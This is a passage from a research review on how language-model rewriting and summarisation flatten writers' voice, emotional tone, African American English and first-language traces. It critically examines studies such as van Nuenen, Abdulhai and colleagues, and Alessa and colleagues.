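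The evidence for the rise is weak, however. The main effect sizes show a slight fall in the recollections (−0.11), and the rise appears only in a separate breakdown for GPT-5.4. In that breakdown, GPT-5.4 also added contractions to the Reddit posts, which already had the highest rate of the three groups, although a pull toward the middle should have removed some.

The spread of the scores is better evidence that the models flattened style in the strict sense, making the writers harder to tell apart. Van Nuenen measured how much the stories varied on 58 features of style, before and after rewriting. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 78% of the features, Gemini's on 74% and GPT-5.4's on 60%. For Claude, the median reduction in variance was 26%.

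Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its source by finding the original that was closest in style. This method was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. These figures don't show whether the models flattened the differences between writers or shifted every story's style by the same amount. If a model added five commas to every story and removed three contractions, the stories would differ from one another exactly as before, but many rewrites would be closest to another writer's original. Subtracting the average shift before matching would help to show how much of each writer's style remains.

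Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, ranks the models in the opposite order. Van Nuenen computed it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It fell by 23% in GPT-5.4's rewrites, 9% in Claude's and 5% in Gemini's. GPT-5.4 therefore changed the 13 features least but produced the most predictable prose.

A default register might also explain why studies disagree about whether rewriting makes vocabulary more or less diverse. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo improve 3,000 passages from research papers, using ten prompts based on ones their colleagues and students use. Vocabulary became less diverse in these passages, whereas it became more diverse in the personal stories. Perhaps both kinds of text moved toward a similar, intermediate level of diversity. But GPT-3.5-turbo is several years older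 than van Nuenen's models, and nobody has yet given one model both sets of texts, so the difference could just as well come from the model.

### Asking the model to preserve the voice

In van Nuenen's test, asking the model to keep the voice the same reduced the average effect by only 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. Vocabulary diversity still rose by 35%, and phrases of hindsight became more common.

The voice-preserving prompt cut the effect on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the effect on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Contractions don't fit this pattern neatly. Models remove them by default, but under the prompt the average change was close to zero. That average doesn't mean contractions were fully preserved, because GPT-5.4 and Claude added them, and additions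 in some texts can offset removals in others.

Asking Claude to preserve the writer's voice made flattening worse. Its rewrites varied less than the originals on 78% of the 58 features with the ordinary prompt and on 95% with the voice-preserving prompt. The median reduction in variance grew from 26% to 34%. The overall spread of GPT-5.4's and Gemini's rewrites was nearly the same with both prompts. The instruction can therefore bring the average rewrite closer to its source while making the writers sound more alike.

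One of Claude's rewrites suggests how this might happen. A writer who had cheered up a stranger online reported feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude, instructed to keep the writer's voice and emotional tone, added the sentence "Something inside me shifted." It also gave the writer a "deep, almost instinctive need to see the people around me doing okay". These additions dramatise the account and sound more like a published personal essay than like the writer. If Claude treats "voice" as a request for this kind of prose, the instruction will push many different people's writing toward it. Van Nuenen considers a similar explanation but calls it speculative, and chose this example because the change was so large.

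The 32% may not be the limit of what prompting can do. The prompt still included an instruction to improve the text, which is hard to follow while leaving the style alone, and it didn't name any features to keep. A prompt such as "Correct the spelling and leave my contractions and sentence breaks as they are" would be a fairer test of whether a model can preserve a voice on request.

### What the writers did with the same drafts

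Van Nuenen's test has no human comparison, so it can't show how much a person would have changed. Abdulhai and colleagues compared model rewrites of 86 student essays, which argued for or against self-driving cars, with the students' own revisions. The models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) had the same expert comments as the students.

When the students revised, their use of emotional words typically changed by less than 5%. The models' general revisions had 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative words, counted with the NRC Emotion Lexicon. The paper's introduction describes this as "roughly doubling" both, which is well above the measured increases. The models also used 40–60% fewer pronouns and 57–90% more adjectives, while the students again changed little. The increase in emotional words was greater when the models didn't have the expert's comments.

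The students revised by hand, though, and some may have changed little because revising is tedious. A model has no such reason to leave a sentence alone, so part of the gap may reflect the effort of revising more than respect for the original wording.

Abdulhai and colleagues also report that models changed the meaning even when told only to correct the grammar. In one example, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". It replaced the informal "perks" and "cons", and made the claim firmer by dropping "perhaps". It also reversed the comparison, so the sentence now gives a reason for the opposite conclusion.

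That is a serious error, but grammar edits did not typically make large changes. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each revision moved the essay's embedding. When the models had only the grammar instruction, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013. When they also had the expert's comments, it roughly tripled, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the instruction to "revise this essay for grammar" conflicted with advice to change the essay's content. That conflict may explain much of the models' apparent failure to follow the instruction.

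The "minimal" condition is even less of a test of restraint, because its prompt, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", doesn't ask for minimal changes. Without the expert's comments, and measured with another embedding model, GPT-5-mini's shift was 0.240 under this prompt and 0.051 under the grammar prompt. The paper's evidence suggests that people who want a light edit should ask for a specific one, because the models left most of the text alone when the request was narrow and nothing contradicted it.

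Van Nuenen concluded that rewriting mainly changed style, while Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that it changed meaning, though both used the same small embedding model, MiniLM. Van Nuenen found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between stories and their rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models moved the essays further than the students had. These findings are compatible, because a rewrite can be far closer to its source than a random text is, but still further from it than the writer's own revision. Embeddings mix content with style, so neither comparison can show which of the two changed.

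### Tests that found neutral tone

In a February 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi and colleagues compared 50,000 tweets about climate change with versions rephrased by language models. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, strongly positive and negative tweets became more neutral, and so did Amazon product reviews. Newer models had the same effect, and instructions to preserve the sentiment didn't prevent it. ScienceBlog doesn't give the size of the change.

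Eshghi told the technology news site DIGIT that negative texts moved toward neutral more than positive ones did. This both flattens and softens the texts, since their average tone also becomes more positive. The effect may be large enough to matter for research. When Wang and colleagues repeated earlier studies of public opinion on climate change using the rephrased tweets, they got notably different results.

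The researchers proposed two corrections. One is a statistical model that estimates the original sentiment from the rephrased text. The other is fine-tuning (further training) the language model so that its rewrites keep the original sentiment. ScienceBlog reports that the estimates were successful and that fine-tuning showed promise.

The estimates could help a researcher who wants the average sentiment of thousands of posts and knows which ones a model has rephrased, but they can't do much for an individual writer. If an angry complaint and a cheerful one have both become "I have requested this fix three times", no statistical model can identify the angry customer from that sentence. Fine-tuning is more promising for ordinary messages because it acts before the information is lost.

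*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) tested models on arguments, including the same student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used. The prompt included three examples of revised arguments and asked for an improved version. The sentiment score fell on all the English texts. One of the paper's headings says that the models make the tone more negative, while the paper concludes that tone becomes more neutral. Both descriptions fit because the originals were slightly positive, so a lower score brought them closer to neutral.

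The change was tiny. For the largest model, a version of Llama 3.1, the average score fell from about 0.132 to 0.114 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huber and Niklaus also counted how many texts' scores changed by more than 20% of their original value, and found that 335 fell, 211 rose and 203 did neither. But for an essay with a score of 0.11, a 20% change is only 0.022, which swapping a word or two could easily cause, so these counts are weak evidence that anyone's tone had noticeably changed.

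Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred Llama's rewrites 79% of the time. Llama had often added headings, and sometimes bullet points, which can make an argument easier to follow but also make it read more like a report.

### Whether the findings conflict

Two of these tests seem to show that rewriting adds emotion, and two that it takes emotion away.

| Test | Source texts | Measure | Change in the rewrites |
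|---|---|---|---|
| *Voice Under Revision* | Personal stories | Emotion words per 100 words | Up 14% |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Student essays | Positive and negative words, counted separately | Up 37–54% and 24–38% |
| Wang and colleagues, as reported by ScienceBlog | Climate tweets and product reviews | Sentiment score | Closer to neutral |
| Huber and Niklaus | Student essays and short arguments | Sentiment score | Slightly less positive in English, more positive in German |

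The results probably conflict largely because the tests counted different things. Van Nuenen's figure is the number of emotion words per 100 tokens, which may include punctuation marks as well as words. It can rise without any new emotion words if the rewrite cuts other words. Function words, which rarely express emotion, fell by 8.4% in the rewrites.

To illustrate, suppose that 55% of the words in the original stories are function words. After a fall of 8.4%, they make up 50.4%, and the share of all other words rises from 45% to 49.6%:

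49.6 / 45 ≈ 1.10

If the same fraction of those other words is emotional as before, the density of emotion words rises by about 10%. The measured increase was 14%, so the models would have added only about 4% more emotion relative to the story's other content. The 55% is an assumption, and with 45%, which is plausible if the total includes punctuation, the density would rise by about 7%. With either figure, tighter prose could account for roughly half or more of van Nuenen's increase.

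The same effect can't account for most of the increase in the student essays. On the 55% assumption, function words would have to fall by about 30% to raise the density of positive words by 37%. Pronouns fell by more than that, but they are only one kind of function word, and another kind, coordinating conjunctions such as "and", increased. Cutting function words would also raise positive and negative words by the same percentage, but positive words rose more. The models must have added some positive words or replaced neutral words with positive ones.

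A rewrite can add emotion words and still make a text more neutral if the added words are weak. If a model replaces one "great" (3.1 in the VADER lexicon) with two mentions of "good" (1.9), the number of positive words doubles while their average strength falls by more than a third. Polished prose may contain many of these mild words. Positive and negative words also partly cancel out in a sentiment score, so a rewrite that adds both can score the same as the original.

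The change in sentiment also depends on how positive or negative the source was. If rewriting moves all texts toward neutral, angry tweets will become more positive on average, and mildly favourable essays will become more negative. The same flattening could therefore explain both the more positive average that Eshghi described and the fall in Huber and Niklaus's scores. It doesn't explain the German results, where mostly neutral texts became much more positive after rewriting. However, Huber and Niklaus scored the German texts with a different classifier, which may have been less reliable on text written by a model.

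The clearest gap in the evidence is an unexplained difference between two studies of the same student essays. Abdulhai and colleagues found more positive words in the rewrites, while Huber and Niklaus found lower sentiment scores. Both studies used the same drafts, so the topic can't explain the difference, but their models, prompts and measures all differed. Scoring one set of rewrites with both measures would show whether the findings conflict. Newer models are also worth testing, because the most recent ones in any of these tests are van Nuenen's, from early 2026.

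### How faithful the rewrites seem to people

None of these scores shows whether a person would recognise the original tone in the rewrite. In *Identifying Public Response Topics...*, Xin, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question of four experts in fields such as health communication and linguistics. The source texts were replies, many of them angry or sarcastic, to tweets by the CDC, the main US public health agency. The researchers wanted models to tidy up these replies so that software could sort them by topic.

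Both prompts told the model to keep the meaning. One asked for a light rephrasing that fixed the grammar and clarified the sentences, and the other asked for formal English in the style of a public health report. The experts compared 30 replies with both rewritten versions and rated how well each version preserved the meaning, stance or intent, and tone, on a single scale from 1 to 5.

The light versions averaged 4.38 and the formal ones 3.42. Experts scored 87.5% of the light versions 4 or higher, but only 43% of the formal ones. One expert commented that the meaning and intent were often similar while the tone differed, but the experts gave a single rating for all three qualities, so the scores can't confirm this. The experts could easily tell which version was formal, and may have marked it down partly for that reason.

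In one published example, a person begins "Are you kidding me with this?" and warns parents, "Don't be stupid enough to let your perfect baby be a guinea pig". Gemini 2.5 Flash's light rewrite of the warning is "Don't be foolish and allow your healthy child to be a test subject", which is less rude and less tender but still a warning to parents. Its formal rewrite begins "Concerns have been raised regarding potential adverse effects" and then recommends "informed decision-making". This turns the warning into general advice that the writer never gave, even though the prompt forbade new claims.

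This example also helps explain how a word count could differ from a reader's judgment. A lexicon might well count the negative words "concerns" and "adverse", but hardly any reader would think a furious person wrote the sentence.

The same happened with sarcasm. Another reply lists reasons to distrust the drug company Pfizer and ends with "yup sign me right up" and an eye roll. The light version keeps the joke and the eye roll. The formal one keeps the distrust but replaces the mockery with "significant questions regarding accountability".

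Formal rephrasing often made the topics more coherent, as intended. But Xin and colleagues warn that anger, sarcasm and distrust may be important signals for a health agency. An official who read only the formal versions would learn that people had questions about side effects and accountability, but would have little reason to suspect that some of them had already stopped listening.

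## Dialect, first language and social identity

Correcting someone's grammar can change the meaning of what they said. In African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar, "she be late" means that she is usually late, while "she is late" means that she is late now. Linguists call this use of "be" the habitual "be". A standard English version needs an extra word to keep the meaning. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) pairs "He be doing too much" with "He is always doing too much."

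Suppose a tenant tells a housing office that "the heat be out", meaning that it keeps going out, and a model records this as "the heat is out". An engineer who finds a warm radiator will wrongly close the case.

Other corrections are less risky. "I don't never have no problems" means the same as "I don't ever have any problems", so replacing the first with the second keeps the facts, but it still normalises the speaker's dialect.

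At least one model can reliably recognise grammatical features of African American English (AAE). De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had models look for five such features in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. With prompts the models had written for themselves, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.91 when it could reason before answering and 0.69 when it couldn't. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. But when the models had to continue the conversations, all of them used less AAE than the speakers had, and Gemini with reasoning, which was best at recognising AAE, used it least.

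Human transcribers make these mistakes too. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which court reporters transcribed AAE far less accurately than their certification requires.

### Whether models prefer standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) measures which of two existing texts a model prefers and whether it judges the two alike, not how it rewrites text. The researchers took 17,479 tweets by probable speakers of African American English (AAE), had Gemini 3 Flash translate each into Standard American English, and then had it translate the result back into AAE. They call this collection REAL-AAE. Three native speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the translations, and all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived in 91.3% of cases. That figure measures their agreement, not the share of translations that were accurate.

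The study tested six open-weight models: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1, Phi-3 Medium, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One of its measures, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), concerns sentiment. Each model labels the tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and cDGI is the probability that the original and the standard version get the same label, given that the original and the back-translation do:

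cDGI = P(original label = standard label | original label = back-translation label)

The condition is meant to exclude tweets whose meaning changed in translation. The scores ranged from 0.87 for Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1, so between 13% and 48% of these tweets got a different label in standard English. A language model used to measure tone may therefore score a speaker's mood differently when a rewrite changes only the dialect.

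But the higher figure is probably mostly noise. The study's other results imply that Llama 3.1 gave the original and the back-translation the same label only about half the time, which is hardly more often than it did for the original and the standard version. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1. A model this erratic will sometimes give matching labels by chance, so the condition can't filter out its errors. The other four models were steadier, changing their label for about 3–9% of back-translations and 15–22% of standard versions, which suggests an effect of dialect.

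The researchers split each AAE tweet and its standard version in two, then tested which ending the models preferred after a given opening. After an AAE opening, the standard ending was easier for all six models to predict. When the models had to choose an ending, four chose the standard one 55–70% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 showed no preference, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time.

These results mix dialect with spelling. In one example, Mistral preferred "when I'm on hold for less than one minute, it will hang up" to "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp". The researchers count this as a preference for standard English, but the capitals and the extra "p" are not part of AAE grammar. The choices also depended on where the researchers split the tweets. With other splits, Phi-4's share of AAE endings rose from 40% to as much as 60%. The researchers attribute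 this to standard endings that no longer fitted their openings. They rely more on the models' probabilities, which favoured standard English wherever the tweets were split but would also favour standard spelling.

The preference was strongest for tweets with sentence-level features of AAE, especially multiple negation such as "ain't nobody". It was weaker for the group of features that includes the habitual "be". If the same pattern holds in rewriting, models will most readily correct multiple negation, and losing it rarely changes the facts.

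The researchers then tried to reduce the preference with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without further training. They recorded these activations as each model read AAE and standard versions of 7,000 tweets, and averaged the difference. They then added a multiple of this average at the four layers that seemed to affect the preference most. The table shows how much each method increased the share of AAE endings that the models chose after an AAE opening.

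| Method | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An instruction to treat the dialects as equivalent | 2–6 |
| Four worked examples | 5–10 |
| Fine-tuning on endings that match the dialect | 6–12 |
| Activation steering | 18–24 |

After steering, the models chose the AAE ending 50–66% of the time, so they still often switched to standard English. The comparison is also unfair to prompting, because the instruction told models to ignore dialect and judge only the meaning, and a model that obeyed would have had no reason to prefer the AAE ending. In a separate test without steering, the researchers asked for the "most stylistically consistent" ending, which is closer to what a user would want. Four of the six models still favoured the standard ending, choosing it from 51% of the time for Mistral to 63% for the two Phi models.

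The best evidence for steering comes from text the models wrote themselves. The three native speakers compared endings for 200 tweets without knowing which model had been steered. They judged the steered ending a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They also flagged 35% of the unsteered endings as exaggerated AAE, compared with 5% of the steered ones.

None of these tests measures how often a model changes dialect when it relays what someone said. A preference for standard endings might have no effect when the model only copies a quotation. It is more likely to matter when the model has to find new words for the speaker, such as when it paraphrases a complaint or tidies a transcript. De Timmerman and colleagues mention a more direct test from 2023, in which models converted texts between AAE and standard English and routinely failed to preserve the meaning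 and tone of the AAE.

### Traces of a first language

Normalising can also remove signs of a writer's first language, such as a Japanese speaker's tendency to leave out "the". Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, measured these signs by training classifiers to guess a researcher's native language from a paper's title and abstract. They tested the classifiers on 1,200 computational linguistics papers by authors from eight groups: American and British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The native-language labels used to check the guesses are estimates based on authors' names and affiliations.

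| Classifier | F1, up to 2015 | F1, 2016–2022 | F1, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.637 | 0.620 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.598 |

Random guessing would score about 0.125. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, and the later drop in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. Utami and Sasano point out that machine translation improved greatly around 2016. Computational linguists also often write about their own language, and a paper on Japanese word order is easy to attribute to a Japanese speaker, however good its English is. Scores would therefore fall if authors turned to other topics, even if their style stayed the same. Utami and Sasano acknowledge that this could have contributed.

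Their rewriting experiment is better evidence because the topic stays the same. GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B rewrote the abstracts under three prompts, which Utami and Sasano describe as increasingly strong. The first asked for proofreading, the second for a rewrite to the standard of a high-quality publication, and the third for corrections to grammar, spelling and phrasing, although the third sounds milder than the second. F1 fell by 0.146 to 0.354, depending on the period and the models. For the oldest abstracts, GPT-4o's rewrites lowered the Qwen classifier's score from 0.726 to 0.462, a drop about two and a half times as large as the decline across the three periods.

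Utami and Sasano report only averages over the three prompts, so we can't tell whether proofreading alone would remove the traces. They consider the results an upper bound, since real authors are likely to use a model on only some passages of an abstract.

It is less clear what the rewritten English resembles. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the share of British ones that the Qwen classifier recognised fell from 56% to 11%, and it labelled many more abstracts American. Utami and Sasano conclude that writing tools lean toward American English. But many rewrites were also labelled Korean. The published precision and recall figures imply that the Gemma classifier gave that label to more than half of GPT-4o's rewrites of the newest abstracts, although Korean authors wrote only one in eight of those abstracts. GPT-4o presumably doesn't write like a Korean researcher, so the classifier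 may have learned to associate some feature of recent, polished prose with its Korean examples. Its labels are therefore a poor guide to the style the rewrites share, although the rewrites are certainly harder for it to tell apart.

### Age, gender and other personal traits

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of loss on a larger scale, using more than 880,000 texts. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Most of the texts are Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts, which the researchers used to track changes over time. In all three sources, variation in the complexity of people's writing fell after ChatGPT's release, though in the abstracts it had started falling earlier, as in Utami and Sasano's data.

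There is much less direct evidence about rewriting. In one study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The headline result is that variation in complexity fell by 21–50%. In the main table, ten of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and source show a statistically significant fall. One of the other two shows a smaller fall, and in the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variation rose by 23%. Complexity is the average of five measures, four of which concern vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether emotion or politeness changed.

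Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of the rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their sources, and concluded that the models had kept the core meaning. They are probably right about most of the texts, but the score is too coarse to rule out small changes of fact. Changing "she be late" to "she is late" replaces one word, which would hardly affect the embedding of a long story.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then ran them on the rewrites. The F1 score fell by six percentage points on average, a sizeable drop given that the classifiers were only modestly better than chance on the original texts.

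| Trait | Chance | Original texts | Rewrites | Share of the advantage over chance that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 15% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 64% |

Both rows come from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, who may differ from ordinary writers in how they express age and gender. When the classifiers misjudged the author of a rewrite, they more often guessed someone older, male or a Democrat.

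A classifier trained on human prose may do badly on rewrites just because they have all shifted in style, even if the differences between authors remain. Training a new classifier on the rewrites would test this. In a similar test, Sourati and colleagues checked whether known links between words and traits still held in the rewritten texts. The link between gender and the use of negative emotion words shrank from a Cohen's d of 0.25 to 0.09. The correlation between neuroticism and the use of negative emotion words didn't weaken, at 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

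Some of the reported losses are very small. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that rewriting weakened. The correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055. It was no longer statistically significant, but the change would make no practical difference to anyone guessing a writer's personality.

The three models were also old when the paper was published, all dating from 2024 or earlier, and current models may be much better at following instructions to leave a text alone. Still, the three models from early 2026 in *Voice Under Revision* also made writers' styles less varied, so the general problem has persisted since GPT-3.5.

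### What speakers want

Many writers are glad when a model removes traces of their dialect or first language. A Korean researcher may want reviewers to focus on her argument rather than her mistakes with "a" and "the", and a job applicant who speaks African American English at home may have good reason to expect prejudice if she uses it in a cover letter. Removing clues to age or gender can also protect people from discrimination.

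*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they would want a model to use African American English (AAE). Their answers depended on the setting. Respondents tended to want standard English when a model was completing their own emails. For text messages, more of them accepted a system that detects how the user is writing and matches it. In casual settings, many wanted to be able to switch between the two themselves. The respondents were recruited online and most had attended college, so other speakers may have different preferences. But a policy of always standardising or always matching would have gone against what many of these respondents wanted.

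A model that matches a dialect can also caricature it. In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans rated short passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a scale from −2 to 2 for containing features of AAE, interview continuations written by GPT-4o mini scored 1.18, while the real speakers' words scored 0.18. On average, raters didn't find most of the models' AAE mocking or offensive. The exception was Llama 3's imitation tweets, which scored 0.14 for sounding like mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets. The averages also hide some bad cases, such as a Mixtral passage that included "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?" One rater strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black speech.

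Dunlap and McCoy's counts suggest why such text can seem both heavily marked and wrong. They asked three models to speak as African Americans being interviewed, and compared the output with real interviews. Gemma 2 used "ain't" in 254 of every 10,000 sentences, while the real speakers used it in 85. But it used the habitual "be" in only 5, while the speakers used it in 30. The model overused a word that nearly everyone associates with the dialect and underused a feature whose grammar it would have to get right. The invented life stories also often included absent fathers, gangs and poverty.

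De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which Black users of AI writing tools felt alienated both when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it. A model that edits or relays someone's words can avoid both problems by leaving the dialect as it is, instead of composing AAE of its own, unless the speaker asks for a change.

### Correcting someone else's words

An author who asks a model to put her own words into standard English can check the result. If "the heat be out" has become "the heat is out", she can restore the lost meaning that the heat keeps going out. When a model corrects a quotation in a report, the speaker usually never sees the change. Readers take quotation marks to mean that these are her exact words, so the correction is inaccurate even if it preserves every fact.

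The loss is hard to reverse, because nothing in "the heat is out" shows that the tenant said "be". A model that later tried to restore her dialect would have to guess, and might caricature it. The loss is especially damaging in interviews and oral histories, because readers take their wording as evidence of how a particular person speaks. Van Nuenen found that models pulled oral histories toward the models' own default register.

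Exact quotation can also mislead readers who don't know AAE. They may take "the heat be out" for a slip and make the same error as the model. A note can prevent this, as in "The heat be out" (it goes out regularly). A paraphrase without quotation marks is also fair if it keeps the habitual meaning: the tenant says that her heating regularly fails.

A report should treat everyone's speech the same way, whichever form it uses. If a model tidies a housing manager's hesitations and half-finished sentences but quotes a tenant exactly, readers will get a false impression of how differently the two speak.

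## Summaries of reviews, interviews and conversations

A summary has to drop most of a speaker's words, and it often combines many people's words in one paragraph. A model that summarises therefore chooses which feelings to mention and how to express them, and either choice can change the tone.

### Sentiment before and after

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Their paper is the published version of the one that introduced the framing-change fraction, the share of summaries whose sentiment label differs from the source's.

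| Model | Changed labels, reviews | Changed labels, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The paper's headline result, 26.42%, is the average of these twelve figures. It was 21.86% in an earlier version, and the whole increase comes from adding Gemma and Qwen. All six models are now old or small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems.

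Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and when Alessa and colleagues checked it on 500 Amazon reviews, it agreed with the reviewers' star ratings, grouped into three classes, 92% of the time. At that accuracy, independent errors alone would change the label in about 15% of pairs, which is roughly the share of reviews that three of the models changed. The labeller's real error rate is likely to be lower, partly because some reviewers choose stars that don't match what they write.

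The interviews are harder to judge, since that check covered only reviews. Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) found in *To Labor is Not to Suffer* that language models can mislabel neutral statements because they associate a word or situation with an emotion. A model might label a calm interview about a flood as negative just because floods are bad.

### Which way the labels moved

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Alessa and colleagues report how often the four original models changed in each direction, as a percentage of all 1,000 summaries in each set.

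| Source and model | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Neutral to positive | Neutral to negative | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Reviews, Llama 3 8B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
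| Interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interviews, Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Interviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 2.4 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In the reviews, the most common change is from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues infer that models tend to downplay positive sentiment. But this change would also be the most common if most of the reviews were positive, as Amazon reviews usually are. If, hypothetically, 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 200 negative, GPT-3.5-turbo would have turned negative reviews neutral almost twice as often as positive ones (39 of 200, or 20%, compared with 74 of 700, or 11%).

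The table still contains good evidence of flattening in the reviews. If labelling errors were equally common in sources and summaries, they would move about as many texts from neutral to positive as from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries moved 26 reviews from neutral to positive and 74 from positive to neutral. They also moved 39 from negative to neutral but only 5 from neutral to negative.

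However, the summaries show little sign of softening. For three of the four models, about as many reviews became more positive as became more negative (79 and 81 for GPT-3.5-turbo). Phi-3-mini's summaries were more negative on balance.

In the interviews, changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Llama 3 8B turned 89 negative interviews neutral and 80 neutral ones negative. Only Phi-3-mini's two counts differ by more than chance could plausibly explain. More labels changed in the interviews than in the reviews, but the evidence of a consistent shift in tone is weaker.

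A sentiment label can also miss how the tone changed. In one example, a reviewer uses "love" three times about a Samsung tablet, then lists its faults, returns it and writes "I am disappointed because I thought I would like the Samsung." In GPT-3.5-turbo's summary, the reviewer "enjoyed" the tablet. The summary includes the faults and the return but omits the disappointment. The label changed from neutral to negative, presumably because faults take up more of the summary than of the review. But the affection and the disappointment are both weaker in the summary, so most readers would probably call it flatter.

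One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and that a slight change of tone can be reasonable editorial judgement. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the writer's own judgement, and that people couldn't write summaries on the scale companies need. Their first point is persuasive, but without human summaries we can't tell whether the flattening comes from language models or from shortening a long text. This matters because the researchers had selected the longest reviews that fitted the models' limits, so the summaries had to leave out a lot.

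### Attempts to keep the sentiment

Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways to reduce these and other distortions. UC San Diego's news article about the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that none of them worked in every case.

Suppressing negative words was the most effective way to preserve the sentiment of reviews, at least with Llama 3 8B. The method lowers the probability of words with negative associations each time the model picks its next word. Alessa and colleagues report that this reduced the share of reviews with changed sentiment labels from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference of nine reviews in 1,000 that could easily be chance.

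Suppressing negative words would be a bad idea even if the improvement were real. It may stop some positive reviews from becoming neutral, but it could also make the model more likely to play down a complaint. The framing-change fraction doesn't measure the direction of a change, so it could improve while angry reviews became milder. A company that used this method might get fewer changed labels overall but lose the word "cancelling" from the phone customer's message.

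Summaries already tended to resemble the beginning of a review more than the middle. As a side effect of the method, the share that did so by a clear margin rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. This can affect tone when a writer's mood changes partway through, as it does in the tablet review.

Telling Llama 3 8B not to alter the sentiment made almost no difference. The share of changed labels rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews. Shuffling the sentences of a review before summarising it raised the share to 21.2%, which suggests that the model relies partly on sentence order to infer the writer's overall opinion.

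Other researchers have had more success at controlling sentiment. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) controlled it well by changing models' internal activations during summarisation, much like the steering that other researchers used for dialect, but strong steering caused repetition and invented facts. Prompts had a weaker effect and did less damage. Both methods require choosing a target sentiment, so a system that used either one to preserve tone would first have to measure the tone of each source correctly.

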